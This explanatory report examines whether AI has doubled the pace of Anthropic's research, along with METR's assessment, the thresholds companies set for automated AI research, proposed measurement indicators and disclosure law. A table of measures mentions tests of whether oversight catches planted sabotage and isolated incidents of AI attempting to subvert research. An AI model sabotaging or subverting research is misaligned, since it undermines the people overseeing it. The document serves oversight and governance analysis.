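Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to speed up. Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but outsiders can't see the redacted case, so they can rely on it only as far as they trust METR.

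Anthropic also had money at stake. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it was preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever, and investors like to hear that a company's products are improving fast. Yet METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration. In that report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. The listing gives more reason to question what Anthropic chose to disclose than to question METR's calculations.

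A more serious limitation is that the AECI covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a model can grade, and companies train their models on tasks of this kind. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of Anthropic's notes on the index, adds that most of the tests were already too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score less certain. Still, even a doubling confined to well-specified tasks could speed up AI research.

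The 80% attributed to AI can also be challenged. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing for the tests. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive and the company triples its research computing to match. On Greenblatt's weights, software progress triples, with 55% of the speed-up attributed to labour and 45% to computing. Applying this split to METR's estimate cuts AI's share from 80% to 44%.

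METR confidently ruled out training compute as a cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. If Anthropic did expand its compute for experiments, Cotra's third step also changes, because software could then improve three times as fast with researchers who were only three times as productive, instead of the nine times that Cotra's calculation requires.

One reply is that AI may still be the underlying cause, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra computing if AI had not made its researchers so productive. The distinction still matters for predicting what comes next, because a company can give every researcher a better model overnight but can't triple its supply of chips that quickly.

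AI progress can speed up because of a new training method, with little help from AI in the research itself. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, for example, coincided with reasoning models. Even a real acceleration may fade, and Anthropic accepts that its own rising curves may be S-curves, which flatten as returns diminish.

The timing of METR's comparison partly resolves this. Its baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after the earlier step, and the doubling is in addition to that step. The internal models released to staff since Mythos Preview also make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. But Anthropic's progress was relatively slow just before October 2025, which may exaggerate the contrast, and one year is a short time to establish a trend.

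### Fourteen things to measure

Regular, comparable data would settle more of this question than another one-off investigation. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* to track how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work.

Companies have since begun to publish some of the data. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a first snapshot of how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI's reports on its research agents cover some of the same topics.

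| Measure | What it would show | Public by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Yes, routinely |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | A few, mostly from outside the companies |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | How good the monitoring is | Partly, through an outside exercise at OpenAI |
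| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Yes, routinely |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability | The pace of software progress | Outside estimates only |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | How useful people find AI | Partly, from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Who is steering the research | General descriptions, no regular survey |
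| 8. How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | No regular figures |
| 9. Share of AI-produced work later found faulty | Whether checking keeps up | Partly, from Anthropic's study of past bugs |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether AI is undermining the work | Single incidents, no regular count |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people | Outside estimates only |
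| 12. Division of compute between activities | Whether spending is moving towards running AI | Partly, from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | No regular figures |
| 14. Actions AI may take without approval | How much freedom AI has | No full list |

Companies tend to publish measures that are easy to produce and not very sensitive. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results willingly, because they help with marketing and recruitment. The researchers also recognize that test scores may show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is.

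Records of how researchers spend their time would be much more revealing. If AI took over coding, researchers would spend more time checking results and choosing experiments, and software that tracks their work could record the change as it happened. The software would also measure how much of their time goes to coding, which Kwa assumes is half. The obstacles are the cost of building it and researchers' privacy.

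Chan and colleagues stress that the measures work best in combination. More AI involvement in important decisions might be harmless if the work were reliable, but would be alarming if the share of faulty work were also rising. For the most sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their computing power and what share of their spending goes to it, they suggest confidential reports to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

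We could test the claim that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace by using data on software progress (5), the number of researchers (11) and the division of compute (12) to check whether progress sped up without faster growth in staff or compute. METR saw internal data on algorithmic progress and staff numbers, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

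## What thresholds have been set, and have any been crossed?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold was a doubling in the pace of AI progress, caused at least partly by AI. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

A threshold is a level of AI-driven research that a company names in advance, along with the safeguards or disclosures that will follow if it reaches that level. Deciding early matters because a company with a valuable new model will be tempted to find reasons why the model is safe enough. Some safeguards, such as protection against a hostile state's hackers, also take a long time to build. Anthropic singles out AI research partly because, if it sped up enough, every other danger on the company's list, such as help with making biological weapons, could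 develop very quickly.

### Three companies' definitions

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. There are two ways to meet its threshold for automated research:

1. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

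The second route requires progress to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

A doubled rate means two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 27-fold instead of threefold.

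OpenAI set two thresholds for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either an agent better than any human research scientist or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

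Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also set two levels. The first applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the February 2025 version gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. The second applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | Before or after research speeds up? | Who judges | What follows |
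|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Ability to replace all research staff | Cost of current staff | Probably after | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports | Security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests, a public report |
| Anthropic, doubling | Pace of overall AI progress | Expected and fastest past rates without AI's help | After if observed, before if expected | The same | The same |
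| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | Researchers in 2024 | During | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability, or time per generation | Best human scientists, or 2024's pace | Before for the first sign, after for the second | The same | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Past rates | After | Google DeepMind | Stronger security and a safety review |
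| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do a whole team's work | Cost of the team | Probably after | Google DeepMind | Still stronger security and a safety review |

OpenAI's staff survey gives a rough idea of how close the company is to the High threshold. In the median answer, six people with agents were worth about ten without them, a gain of two-thirds of a colleague per person. High requires the equivalent of a whole assistant per person, though an assistant may be worth less than a colleague. The survey was hypothetical, but it suggests that OpenAI is close enough that whether it has crossed the threshold depends on how it interprets "equivalent".

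### How Anthropic reached its verdict

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Besides criticizing the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it. It also asked for measures that would change earlier.

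The next risk report, published in August, described the situation as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was still plausible.

METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the company was.

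In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) says in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

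Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened to it in the past. It also said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that it was still assessing the data and had not yet designated any current model as exceeding it.
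- **10 November:** It said it had determined that the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It removed the line about current models.

Between the last two versions, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The day before the final version, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statement appears in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks.

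Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. It makes sense for the policy to allow a verdict based on expectation, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. If the pace had doubled by 15 July, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress at the old rate before it declared the threshold met.

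But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. The declaration is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic believes, but it adds little to METR's evidence about how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

### Twice as fast as what?

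The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a company's models are gaining 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first two baselines below are the rates Epoch AI found for leading models before and after progress sped up in 2024. The third assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the latest increase, as in METR's rough guess about Anthropic.

| Baseline | Points a year | Current pace compared with the baseline |
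|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 6 | 4.7 times |
| Since reasoning models | 14 | 2 times |
| What the company would manage today without AI's help | 16.8 | 1.7 times |

The first baseline is the easiest to beat. Progress across the whole industry more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14, so Google DeepMind's example threshold of twice the 2020–2024 rate may already have been crossed when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration didn't require AI to automate research, so a threshold also needs a test of what caused the acceleration.

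Cotra's conclusion relies on a baseline like the second, but Anthropic's policy also requires meeting the third, which is harder. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. If AI's share is 44%, as Tadepalli's argument about research computing implies, the 1.7 in the last row falls to 1.3. Taken literally, METR's central estimates therefore do not show that Anthropic had met the threshold by October. Anthropic could still meet it by expecting further acceleration, which is the reason it gave.

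The second baseline is also open to disagreement. It is the fastest extended rate of progress without much help from AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average. If that average was 14 points a year but three consecutive generations had improved at a rate of 17, a pace of 28 would be twice the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. The baseline also depends on when AI's help is judged to have become significant. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had other causes, which would make that faster period part of the baseline and raise the threshold.

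The measure of progress matters too. Anthropic's August report described an internal model called Model 2. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not polish its general skills. A model like this could speed up research considerably while barely moving an index of overall ability, because the effect would show up only in the models it helped to build.

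### What the declaration changed

Under its plan for this threshold, Anthropic says it will carry out ambitious security research, test its models' goals and behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It also wants to keep complete records of important AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, which it calls having "eyes on everything". The plan does not include slowing down.

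Anthropic finished one of the planned measures before it declared the threshold met. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or beat hundreds of outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic considered the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early.

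The policy also contains much more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a company should be able to make a strong case that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development.

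Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. This was the most burdensome consequence of crossing a threshold, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company crossed this threshold nine months later.

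Anthropic has since taken a step that the policy doesn't require. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not by itself slow the research loop, because Anthropic's staff can use a model that the public never sees.

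Anthropic told investors that it has no plans to let Claude design and build future leading models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes possible. It was considering changing the policy to preserve human control, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. Such a rule would limit the self-improvement loop more directly than any measure already planned.

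### Indicators proposed from outside

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025, with participants from leading companies, government and universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sets out the indicators that came out of the workshop.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Early or late? | Main weakness |
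|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Doing tasks that take people months, handling vaguely defined work, learning on the job | May be early | Few good measures exist |
| Tests of research skills | Engineering, running experiments, having ideas, setting strategy | Early | Tests differ from real work |
| Company records | Spending, hiring, size of delegated tasks, gap between internal and public models | Late | Companies keep them private |

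Toner and colleagues arrange the research skills as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom and strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warn that evidence about the top may arrive only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly machines climb from one rung to the next. If the second rung took two years and the third took one, the fourth might take even less time, although two intervals are a weak basis for a forecast.

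The companies' thresholds mostly concern the top of this ladder or the overall pace, so they give little warning. Some company records would be more useful. One is the share of computing power a company gives to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. Computing power is expensive, so a company that raised this share from 5% to 60% would be showing real confidence in AI's judgement. Another useful record is the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be listed as first author.

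Toner and colleagues also ask whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do. If they do, people could remain central to AI research even while it moves very fast. A threshold based only on pace would not distinguish a laboratory where this happens from one where people had stopped contributing.

### What the law requires

Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for frontier AI did not focus on these indicators, so the public had to rely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

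California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, comes closest to a binding duty. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Those assessments should cover automated research, since a company whose agents do much of its research is using its models internally. But SB 53 sets no threshold for automated research and doesn't require companies to report how fast they are progressing.

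It also doesn't necessarily bind Anthropic to the doubling threshold. In its policy, Anthropic calls the document a voluntary framework and says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

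Securities law had a more visible effect on Anthropic. Companies that sell shares in the United States can be liable if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Lawyers would usually rather warn of too many risks than too few, which biases this kind of disclosure. The disclosure requirement also applies only to companies that sell shares to the public.

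### Can a company hold itself to a threshold?

Because Anthropic had set a numerical threshold, METR could check the company's figures against it, and Anthropic eventually had to say whether it had crossed the threshold. Without one, Anthropic could have kept describing its research as "significantly faster" indefinitely. A company can report rising test scores or staff survey results without having to give such an answer.

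However, companies can change the thresholds they set. In March 2025 Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The current policy has no equivalent, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on obvious dangers even when no model has technically crossed a threshold.

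The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that people should judge each policy revision on its merits, and that the aim should be to stop bad reasons from undoing good policies, not to make every revision difficult. This is reasonable while a threshold is far away, but less reassuring when a company is close to one, because it then has the most to gain from a change. The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks the company may have crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's favour, it later declared the threshold met under that same version.

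Anthropic had incentives both to make the declaration and to avoid it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept that plan may welcome news that research is accelerating. But the declaration also commits Anthropic to expensive security work and invites closer scrutiny from regulators. It is hard to say which way these incentives would bias the verdict.

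Outside review helps, but so far it has depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic has a trust that can request an external review of the risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research under a separate agreement with the company and published its findings almost four months after the date the report described.

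A company could make its threshold much harder to reinterpret later by publishing the baseline, in points a year on a named index, before it measures its next models. It would also need to say in advance how it will estimate AI's share of any increase. Anthropic's policy specifies neither, and different choices of baseline and estimation method can change the result from 4.7 times to 1.3 times for the same rate of model improvement.
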